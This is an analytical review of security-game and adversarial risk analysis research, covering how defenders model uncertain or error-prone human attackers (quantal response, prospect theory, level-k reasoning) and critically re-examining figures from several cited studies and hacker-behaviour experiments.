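An appendix by Rios Insua and colleagues compares their method, adversarial risk analysis, with a game in which the defender knows the attacker's payoffs exactly. An organisation has to link two data centres on a shared campus, where an insider may steal data. It can use the campus network as it is, add protection for 25,000, or lay a dedicated line for 100,000. In the game, the insider pays 12,000 to attack and gains up to 33,000, depending on how much data he gets. He can expect to gain only about 8,700 from the protected network, so he wouldn't attack it, and the organisation chooses that option. In the adversarial risk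 analysis, the organisation is uncertain about his payoffs. His maximum gain may be anywhere between 10,000 and 50,000, and his cost between 10,000 and 20,000. The chance that he attacks the protected network is then 18%, and the organisation lays the dedicated line.

The organisation in this example is so averse to risk that the line becomes the better choice once the chance of attack exceeds about 3%. Rios Insua and colleagues conclude that their approach is more robust. But the gain comes from allowing for uncertainty about the insider's payoffs. A Bayesian game with the same distributions would also recommend the line, because the insider sees the network before he acts.

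### Ranges instead of probabilities

A defender may know too little to put a probability distribution on the attacker's payoffs. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) use only the lowest and highest value that each payoff could take. For any coverage, they find the targets a rational attacker might choose given payoffs within those ranges, and score the coverage by the defender's worst outcome among those targets. A target can be ruled out only if the most the attacker could get from it is less than the least he could get from some other target.

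If the firm knows that its attacker is the profit-seeker, who values the database at 5 and the website at between 0.5 and 1.5, this method gives 77% coverage of the database. The firm then loses at most 1.38 on average, wherever in that range his value for the website lies. The firm also chose 77% coverage earlier, when it spread probabilities evenly over the same range, even though it also allowed for a saboteur then.

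Covering both attackers with ranges works less well. The firm would have to assume that the database is worth between 2 and 5 to its attacker and the website between 1 and 6. With those ranges, neither target can be ruled out, so the method chooses the maximin plan, which limits the average loss to 2. Separate ranges leave out the fact that an attacker who badly wants the website cares little about the database, so the firm also has to prepare for someone who badly wants both. If its 70% and 30% probabilities are right, using ranges raises its expected loss from 1.45 to 2.

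The main advantage of ranges is speed. Kiekintveld and colleagues search for the highest payoff the defender can guarantee with the guards available. They solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time an exact method needed for 300. They also tried ranges as a shortcut when the defender does have probability distributions, replacing each distribution with a range around its average. This produced better defences than the best existing methods on uniform distributions, and slightly worse ones than the leading method on bell-shaped distributions. However, they tried eight range widths and reported the best for each setting. Treating the average payoff as exact did badly in every test, much as averaging the thief and the saboteur did.

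Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, argues that a defender facing this kind of uncertainty should hedge. In earlier models, the defender did best by putting nearly all the protection on the most valuable or most vulnerable targets. She points out that nobody would spend a country's whole security budget on smallpox, since terrorists may have no access to the virus or may fear an epidemic at home. In her model, the defender puts some probability on every set of attacker values within a wide region, and the attacker sees the defences before striking. The analyst's move from 83% to 77% coverage is this kind of hedge.

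Hedging can mean leaving some targets unprotected. Bier finds that a target can be too secure even when the extra security is free. Suppose a free device raises the database's protection from 83% to 95% and leaves the website's at 17%. The thief switches to the website, and the firm's average loss from his attack rises from 1 to 2.5. Bier also finds that a defender with very many similar targets should protect none of them, because each is so unlikely to be attacked. A country with one large water system and hundreds of small ones might reasonably defend only the large one. Such a defender may benefit more from finding out what attackers want, or from making attacks harder or more expensive.

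She assumes that protecting a target doesn't change its value to the attacker, so her model excludes hackers like the prestige-seeker at the upgraded shop, who prefer a well-defended target.

### Where the probabilities come from

The quality of these forecasts depends on what the defender assumes about the attacker, and several researchers have developed methods for describing an attacker's objectives. *Modeling Values for Anti-Terrorism Analysis* (Keeney, 2007) sets out procedures for describing the objectives of terrorist organisations and of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2010) starts from the view that terrorists' preferences rest on their values and beliefs. Rosoff and John arrange a terrorist leader's objectives in a tree and have experts on the adversary estimate how the leader would trade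 one against another.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues suggest scoring each of the attacker's options on several motives and adding up the scores with random weights, because the defender can't be sure how much each motive counts. They recommend asking experts how likely the hacker thinks success is, and how likely success would have to be for an attack to be worthwhile, rather than asking directly how likely an attack is. With one set of illustrative answers, the chance of attack is 92% without a defence and 43% with one.

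They also report that asking experts small questions gives far more precise forecasts than asking one direct question, with a variance about 2,500 times smaller, but the comparison is unfair. For the direct question, they assume that the experts know only that a defence makes an attack less likely, so the answers range from 0 to 1. For the small questions, they keep the experts' answers fixed and measure only the random error from a simulation of 10,000 draws. More draws would reduce that error almost to nothing, however badly the experts had judged the hacker. Small questions may still be better, and the researchers planned experiments with people to find out.

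Experts asked about an enemy may also attribute their own views to him. In the case study, the rival gains exactly what the firm loses in customers, and the distributions for his beliefs are centred on the firm's own estimates. The model therefore includes uncertainty about what his attacks would achieve and how much risk he will take, but hardly any about what he wants. This is plausible for a lone competitor, but a firm that applied the same template to a hacktivist would again be modelling the attacker's gains as a copy of its own losses, with some random variation added.

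Ríos Insua and Banks's group argue that a defender can start from its own estimates when the attacker has similar information, then revise them as attacks accumulate. Revision works better for success rates, which logs can record, than for motives. It also takes time, and a firm may see only one serious attack. In *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, John and Rosoff (2014) sought a more direct test by studying two political non-profits that use civil disobedience. They modeled the groups' values with experts who had access to public information about the groups. Ransomware gangs and intelligence agencies publish much less about their aims.

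Updating can't recover a motive to which the firm has given no probability. As a partial remedy, Wang and Bier (2013) ask experts only to rank the attacker's options. Analysts then look for weights that would produce those rankings, including a weight for a motive that nobody has identified. Adversarial risk analysis can also cover attackers who don't calculate as the defender expects. In *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Banks and Rios (2016) consider opponents who behave randomly. Banks and colleagues let the defender divide the probability among several ways of thinking, such as a third each for an attacker who plays the equilibrium strategy, one who doesn't plan strategically, and one who plans against a nonstrategic opponent.

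A firm can also check how much it could lose by omitting a motive. With 77% coverage of the database, an unforeseen attacker could do the most damage by hitting the website every time, for an average loss of 2.31. That is only 0.31 more than under the maximin plan, so being wrong about who might attack would add little to the two-target firm's losses. In the case study, by contrast, a firm that forgot the rival would have no reason to buy flood protection.

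Large models are hard to solve because the computer has to solve the attacker's problem again for every draw and every possible defence. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (El-Amine, 2021) calculates how many computations are needed when each side divides its resources among several targets in steps of a tenth. Two targets take about a million computations, three take 4 billion and five take 10 quadrillion. The paper proposes a method that runs most of its simulations on the defences that look promising. The method found the best defence in an example simple enough to solve exactly, but it still has to run some simulations for every defence first, which becomes impractical as the number of defences grows.

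Banks and colleagues accept that dropping the assumption of common knowledge requires heavier computation, and regard faster methods as crucial. Rios Insua and colleagues concede that their framework takes more analysis than the usual risk tables, but think it worth the effort for organisations with a great deal at stake, such as operators of critical infrastructure. That argument is harder to make for their own example, a firm of 60 people choosing among packages that cost at most about €18,000.

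## Attackers who choose imperfectly: a decoy game and laboratory hackers

Every simulated rival in the forecast for the 60-person firm chose the attack that served him best. Quantal response lets an attacker make mistakes. In its usual form, an attacker who expects a payoff of $U_i$ from target $i$ chooses that target with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

where the sum covers every target and $\lambda$ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better ones. If two targets are worth 2 and 1, the attacker chooses the better one 50% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 5. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the attacker becomes perfectly rational. Only the gaps between payoffs matter, so attackers make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.

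An attacker's mistakes can ruin a defence that depends on steering the attacker. In the first example, the firm kept its analyst on the database one night in four, which made both targets equally attractive to the notoriety-seeker. The firm's expected loss was 0.75, but only if the attacker chose the website. An attacker who follows quantal response splits a tie evenly, however high $\lambda$ is, so half the attacks hit the database and the firm loses 2.63 on average.

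| Nights on the database | Firm's loss, perfectly rational attacker | Loss when $\lambda$ is 5 | Loss when $\lambda$ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 34% | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| 47% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.67 |

The second row is the best plan when $\lambda$ is 5, and the third is the best when $\lambda$ is 1. The more error-prone the attacker, the more the firm should guard the database, because a mistaken attack on it would hurt the firm. If the attacker is perfectly rational, the firm loses 0.66 more under the 47% plan than it had to.

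### Decoys on a network full of ties

Ties are common in security games because the best defence tends to make several targets equally attractive. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a defender who uses decoys loses because of these ties. The defender puts a decoy on one machine, chosen at random with probabilities that the attacker knows, and the attacker picks one machine to attack. An attacker who hits the decoy loses 5 times the attacker's own valuation of that machine, and the defender gains the same amount. Otherwise, the attacker gains 10 times the attacker's valuation of the attacked machine, and the defender loses 10 times the defender's valuation of it. Each side also counts the other's spending as its own gain.

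The two valuations differ, so the game isn't zero-sum. But Rahman and colleagues calculate both from the same published severity ratings, and both sides put the highest value on a server with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. The attacker's valuation subtracts the rating for how easy a flaw is to exploit. For a given overall severity, an easier flaw is worth less to this attacker, whereas an attacker who wanted to avoid work would value it more.

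The larger of the two test networks has 16 machines, including three servers with Log4Shell and two gateways with a flaw called Ripple20. A defender who plans for a perfectly rational attacker makes these five machines equally attractive, assumes that the attacker will choose a server, and forecasts a payoff of −76.92. The simulated quantal attackers chose each of the five a fifth of the time. The defender's payoff is −78.2 when a gateway is attacked, so it averaged about −77.4.

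The defender doesn't know $\lambda$. Rahman and colleagues tried six values from 0.5 to 50, both as the defender's guess and as the true value. In all 36 combinations, planning for mistakes beat planning for perfect rationality, but only by 0.03 to 0.49 points, which is less than 1%. They also tried a defender who treated the six values as equally likely. That defence averaged −77.22, against −77.25 for one that assumed $\lambda$ was 2 and −77.44 for one that assumed perfect rationality. On this network, the defender's guess hardly affects the result.

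The gap is much larger when the payoffs come from an older version of the severity ratings. Nine machines then tie, though attacks on some of them hurt the defender far more than attacks on others. The plan for a perfectly rational attacker gets about −80 instead of the −63.1 it forecasts. A plan for $\lambda = 2$ forecasts −65.5 against such an attacker.

The paper's headline gains, 46% to 175%, come from a separate test of 25 versions of the game. Those gains don't match these figures, although the test includes the standard settings. A percentage gain in payoff also means little when the zero point is arbitrary.

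Rahman and colleagues then kept the plan for $\lambda = 2$ and tested it against 18 attackers, some of whom follow quite different rules. It beat the perfect-rationality plan against 12 of them and roughly tied against two. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, who mostly or always choose a single best target. All 18 attackers have the valuations the defender expects, so the tests show that the defence tolerates a wrong theory of how attackers make mistakes, but not whether it tolerates a wrong theory of what they want.

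Even the most error-prone attacker in the 36 combinations, with $\lambda = 0.5$, is quite accurate. Payoffs in this game run to about 100, and this attacker prefers a machine worth 10 points more by odds of about 148 to 1. On the smaller, 8-machine network, Rahman and colleagues also tested $\lambda = 0.1$. The defender did best at this value, scoring −47.3, because an almost random attacker wastes many attacks. The defender scored −48.9 against a perfectly rational attacker and did worst, at −51.2, when $\lambda$ was 0.5. An attacker who makes some mistakes is the most damaging in this game because he wastes few attacks but is too unreliable for the defender to steer.

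### Warnings that are sometimes false

Experiments in which people play attackers give some idea of what real mistakes look like. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (2021), Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues built the Insider Attack Game. Each player acts as an employee trying to steal data from one of six computers while two analysts monitor two of them. Players see each computer's reward, the penalty for being caught and how often an analyst monitors it. After they choose a computer, they may get a warning that it is being monitored, and they can then attack or withdraw for zero points. They do this 100 times, in four rounds with different computers.

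A monitored computer always gives a warning, and an unmonitored one sometimes gives a false one. The designers set the rate of false warnings so that attacking after a warning is worth exactly zero on average:

$$P(\text{warning} \mid \text{unmonitored}) = \frac{m\,|\text{penalty}|}{(1-m)\,\text{reward}}$$

where $m$ is the chance that the computer is monitored. One computer has a reward and a penalty of 5 and a 36% chance of being monitored. The formula gives a false warning 56% of the time when nobody is monitoring it, so a warning appears on 72% of turns and half the warnings are true. In theory the player attacks only on the remaining 28% of turns. Without warnings, the player would always attack and would succeed 64% of the time.

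Cranford and colleagues found that these warnings reduced attacks compared with no warnings, but by less than the theory predicts for a perfectly rational attacker. The theory assumes that a player who gains nothing by attacking withdraws. The same assumption about ties failed in the decoy game, and under quantal response players would attack after half the warnings whatever their $\lambda$. Attacking after a warning isn't clearly a mistake either, because the player loses nothing on average and may find withdrawing dull.

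Cranford and colleagues explain the attacks through memory. Their computer model simulates a player who decides by recalling similar turns and remembers both the expected and actual outcomes. Optimistic expectations accumulate in memory and keep the simulated player attacking after a loss, a form of confirmation bias. The model reproduced people's choices well.

A later experiment tested what happens when attackers miss some of the warnings. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues removed 30% of the warnings, added warnings to 10% of the turns that should have had none, and adjusted the rate of false warnings to compensate. They recruited 111 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, and analysed the 101 with complete data.

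These players attacked less often than players in the 2021 experiment, and less often than the memory model had predicted. Many attacked on about 60% of turns, close to the rate of roughly half that the scheme's calculations give for a perfectly rational player. The defender's losses differed between the two experiments mostly in the first two rounds.

Players had read that a "not monitored" message was always true, but some now attacked after seeing one and were caught. They kept attacking when they saw no warning and became more cautious when they did see one, although the sensible response would have been to trust the "not monitored" message less. Cranford and colleagues suggest that players remembered these surprising losses as though there had been a warning. This explanation is plausible but still needs a new test, because they added it to their model after seeing the data, along with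 a group of simulated players (23%) who ignore warnings altogether. If it is right, the players' mistakes run in a particular direction, which no value of $\lambda$ can produce.

### Paying hackers ten times as much

Zahid Maqbool and co-authors changed the hackers' rewards directly in *Effects of Motivation*, published in *Human Factors* in 2017. They divided 78 people into three groups of 26. Hackers and analysts earned equal rewards in the first group. In the second, a successful attack earned ten times as much as a successful defence, and in the third the ratio was reversed. Half the participants played hackers against a computer analyst that followed its Nash equilibrium strategy, and the other half played analysts against a computer hacker.

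Raising the rewards led to fewer attacks and less defending. The design can't show that money doesn't motivate hackers, because the Nash analyst defends just often enough to make attacking and holding back equally good for the hacker. In the baseline game, an undetected attack earns 5 points and a detected one loses 10, so the analyst defends a third of the time. If the reward rises to 50 and nothing else changes, the analyst defends five-sixths of the time. The hacker gains nothing on average by attacking in either case, and a hacker who is caught five times in six could easily become discouraged.

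Maqbool, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Security*, describe the 2017 result as an increase in attacks, which contradicts the earlier paper's abstract. In their own experiment, 150 engineering students in India played each other in pairs, as hacker and analyst, for 50 rounds, and only the analysts' penalties varied. One group of analysts lost ten times as much for a false alarm, and another lost ten times as much for missing an attack.

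| Analysts' penalties | Analysts defended | Hackers attacked | Nash prediction for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| Ten times higher for false alarms | 31% | 45% | 83% |
| Ten times higher for missed attacks | 62% | 24% | 8% |

The hackers' rewards were the same in all three groups, yet the group that attacked most did so nearly twice as often as the group that attacked least. Someone who saw only the attacks could easily conclude that one group was keener to attack than another. The exact match with the Nash prediction in the first row is a coincidence. An attack against analysts who defended 46% of the time lost 1.9 points on average, so the hackers' best reply was never to attack.

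### Students, online workers and criminals

The participants differ from criminals in skill, stakes and purpose. None of them risked prison, and they played for small sums. In the experiment with missing warnings, they earned $1.50 plus a bonus of one cent per point, capped at $4.50. The Indian students received 50 cents and a bonus of at most 11 cents, so being caught once cost a hacker about six-hundredths of a cent. Online participants in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, who played against four kinds of computer defender, could earn at most $3. Participants in *Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game* received about 70 cents, and one of the top three scorers won a voucher worth about $7.

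Cranford and colleagues acknowledge that online workers lack professional attackers' expertise and motivation, and that professionals might cope better with unreliable signals. When a point is worth a fraction of a cent, boredom or a wish to please the experimenter could easily outweigh the payment.

*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) comes closer to real hacking by using capture-the-flag events, contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. The researchers designed two challenges to exploit people's habit of judging a thing by how closely it resembles a typical example. One drew players away from the real weakness and towards attacks that could not work, and the other had no significant effect. The players had technical skill, but unlike attackers on a real network, they knew that every challenge had a solution.

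One advantage of experiments over records of real attacks is that the experimenter chooses the points. Researchers therefore know roughly what the players are supposed to want, and a departure from the best choice is more likely to be a mistake.

### Fear of failure

Quantal response assumes that attackers see the payoffs correctly but make errors when choosing. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, instead assumes that people distort the payoffs and probabilities before choosing. *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games*, by Thakoor, Jabbari and colleagues, applies prospect theory to a game in which a defender disguises computers so that different kinds look alike. The attacker picks a computer by its appearance and launches an exploit that works on only one kind. If three of five lookalikes are of that kind, the attack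 has a 60% chance of success.

The attacker perceives a computer worth $v$ as worth

$$c\,(v/c)^a$$

where $c$ is the value of the most valuable computer and $a$ is less than 1 for a risk-averse attacker. Suppose $c$ is 10 and $a$ is 0.5. A computer worth 4 then seems worth 6.3. If the attacker has a 40% chance of breaking into the computer worth 10 and an 80% chance with the one worth 4, the true averages are 4 and 3.2, but the perceived ones are 4 and 5.1. The attacker goes for the safer, smaller prize.

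Thakoor and colleagues simulated attackers with various attitudes to risk, estimated a single typical value of $a$ from their choices and planned the disguises for that value. When the attackers were similar and strongly risk-averse, this cut the defender's average loss from 2.71 to 2.18, compared with planning for a rational attacker. When the attackers varied widely and were only mildly risk-averse on average, it raised the loss from 2.89 to 3.09. The simulated attackers followed the theory in both cases, so real ones could give worse results. A more cautious method limits regret, the extra loss the defender suffers from a wrong guess about the attacker. It cut the worst-case regret by up to 40% compared with assuming rationality.

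In full prospect theory, people also overweight small probabilities, but Thakoor and colleagues leave that out to keep the calculation manageable. The remaining behaviour is hard to call irrational, because an attacker who maximises an average of perceived values makes the same choices as a perfectly rational attacker with those values. A criminal who needs to pay rent, for example, may have good reason to prefer a likely 4 to an unlikely 10. Thakoor and colleagues compute the defence by replacing the real values with the perceived ones.

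### Attackers who think only one step ahead

A third approach limits how far the attacker reasons. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Sanjab and Saad, 2016) models an electricity grid whose operator can protect one of its six transmission lines. A level 0 attacker picks a line at random. A level 1 attacker can't calculate what losing each line would cost, so it attacks the one carrying the most power. A level 2 attacker can, and attacks the line whose loss would cost the operator most, about $131,000. None of them considers which line the operator is likely to protect.

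The operator doesn't know the attacker's level. Each level is $\tau$ times as likely as the one below it, so a higher $\tau$ means more capable attackers. Sanjab and Saad report that planning for this mixture of levels improves on the Nash defence by 78% when $\tau$ is 0.5, 67% when it is 1 and 55% when it is 5. They conclude that the gain shrinks as attackers become more capable.

Their own payoff table gives different results. The Nash defence loses about $110,200 against all three attackers, because it makes every line equally attractive.

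| $\tau$ | Chance of levels 0, 1 and 2 | Best line to protect | Operator's average loss | Gain over the Nash defence | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57%, 29%, 14% | The line carrying the most power | $94,300 | 14% | 78% |
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | The costliest line | $95,800 | 13% | 67% |
| 5 | 3%, 16%, 81% | The costliest line | $57,100 | 48% | 55% |

In these figures, the gain is largest when the most capable attackers are the most likely. Level 2 attackers know the grid best, but they always attack the same line, so the operator knows where to expect them. Against random attackers alone, abandoning the Nash defence would gain less than 1%, because they are unpredictable even though they know the least.

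The gain disappears if the attacker guesses that the operator is protecting the most costly line and so attacks the second most costly. The operator then loses about $141,000.

A defender who guesses wrong about the kind of imperfection can also do much worse. Liu, Di and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Multiple Attack Behaviour Models in Cloud Computing*, compute the best monitoring of eight virtual machines against four attackers: one is perfectly rational, one follows prospect theory, one follows quantal response, and one weighs reward, penalty and the chance of detection separately. Against the perfectly rational attacker, the defence designed for that attacker earns 23.5, while the defence designed for prospect theory loses 11.4. Only the defence designed for quantal response earns a positive payoff against all four. This is partly because it monitors every machine at least 94% of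 the time, which is possible only because the model doesn't limit how many machines the defender can watch.

### Odd values or poor choices

An attacker may pass over a rich target because of strange tastes or bad judgement, and in the quantal response model the two can predict the same choices. Only the product of $\lambda$ and the payoff enters the formula, so an attacker with payoffs of 4 and 2 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5 behaves exactly like one with payoffs of 2 and 1 and a $\lambda$ of 1. A modeller can fix the units of the payoffs, but then $\lambda$ holds only for those units. Rahman and colleagues take their suggested range for $\lambda$ partly from physical security experiments that measured payoffs on a different scale, so the same values may not mean the same thing in their game.

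Fixing the units doesn't solve the larger problem. Suppose an attacker chooses each target with a known frequency $P_i$. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the payoffs

$$U_i = \frac{\ln P_i}{\lambda} + k$$

reproduce those frequencies exactly, where $k$ is any constant. One set of frequencies is therefore consistent with a nearly perfect attacker who finds the targets almost equally good and with an erratic one who sees a large difference between them.

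Suppose the firm with one analyst splits the analyst's nights evenly between the database and the website, and 73% of attacks hit the database. At least three explanations fit. The attacker may be careless and want damage, valuing the database at 6 and the website at 3, with a $\lambda$ of two-thirds. Or the attacker may be careful, with a $\lambda$ of 5, and value the two almost equally, at 6 and 5.6. Or there may be many perfectly rational attackers, 73% of whom want damage and 27% notoriety. The firm can tell these explanations apart by having the analyst guard the database on 60% of nights.

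| Explanation | Attacks on the database at 50% coverage | At 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One careless damage-seeker | 73% | 60% |
| One careful attacker with nearly equal values | 73% | 1% |
| A mixture of perfectly rational attackers | 73% | 73% |

The firm could identify the careful attacker after a handful of attacks, but it would need about 100 to tell the careless damage-seeker from the mixture. The test carries little risk for the firm, since its worst possible average loss is lower at 60% coverage than at 50%. The test assumes that attackers notice the change in coverage. If they don't, the frequency stays at 73% under all three explanations, and the firm would wrongly conclude that it faced a mixture.

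Following individual attackers also helps, because a careless attacker who returns several times will switch between targets, while each member of the mixture will keep to one. Some choices are hard to explain by any values, such as attacking the more heavily guarded of two identical servers. An attacker who does that has misread the defences or made a mistake.

At the rates in the earlier table, an attack was worth −1.9 points on average to the Indian students under equal penalties, 0.35 when false alarms carried the heavier penalty, and −4.3 when missed attacks did. Hackers attacked only 45% of the time when attacking was slightly profitable. Quantal response with the experiment's points can't explain this, because it never puts the better of two options below 50%. But if attacking also felt like a loss of 1.2 points, perhaps from caution or dislike of being caught, and $\lambda$ were 0.23,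 the formula would give attack rates of 33%, 45% and 22%, close to the observed 33%, 45% and 24%. This explanation fits two numbers to three averages, so it is only suggestive. Still, the first group alone could not have shown that anything was missing from the hackers' payoffs.

Researchers call working back from choices to payoffs *inverse game theory*. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) is subtitled "The Blessing of Bounded Rationality". Mistakes could be a blessing because their frequency shows how close the other targets come to the best one, while a perfectly rational attacker reveals only which target is best. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) treats the payoffs and $\lambda$ as separate things that the leader, here the defender, must know to choose the best action. In an active method, the leader picks moves partly to learn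 from the responses, as the firm does when it moves its analyst.

Without such variation, modellers tend to assume an answer. Thakoor and colleagues estimate attitudes to risk with a formula that has no separate parameter for mistakes, so the size of the payoffs determines how erratic they assume the attackers are. Sanjab and Saad assume that every attacker wants to cost the operator as much as possible. They therefore have to treat a hacker who attacks the line carrying the most power as bad at calculating, though the hacker might simply want to cut off the most power.

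Cheng, Chen and Hong (2023), in *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game*, model an attacker who sometimes gives the best response and otherwise keeps attacking one favourite target whatever the defender does. They say this attacker has lost "the ability or interest" to do better, without settling which. For repeated games, they propose a defence that fixes a relation between the two sides' average payoffs, however the attacker behaves. This defence does better than the usual Stackelberg defence against a stubborn attacker, and its disadvantage against a perfectly rational one is limited. The defender can use it without knowing why the attacker is stubborn.

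The reason for an attacker's choice still matters to a defender who wants to change it. Clearer evidence that a favourite target is well guarded may deter an attacker who had misjudged its defences, but it won't deter one who wants that target more than any other.
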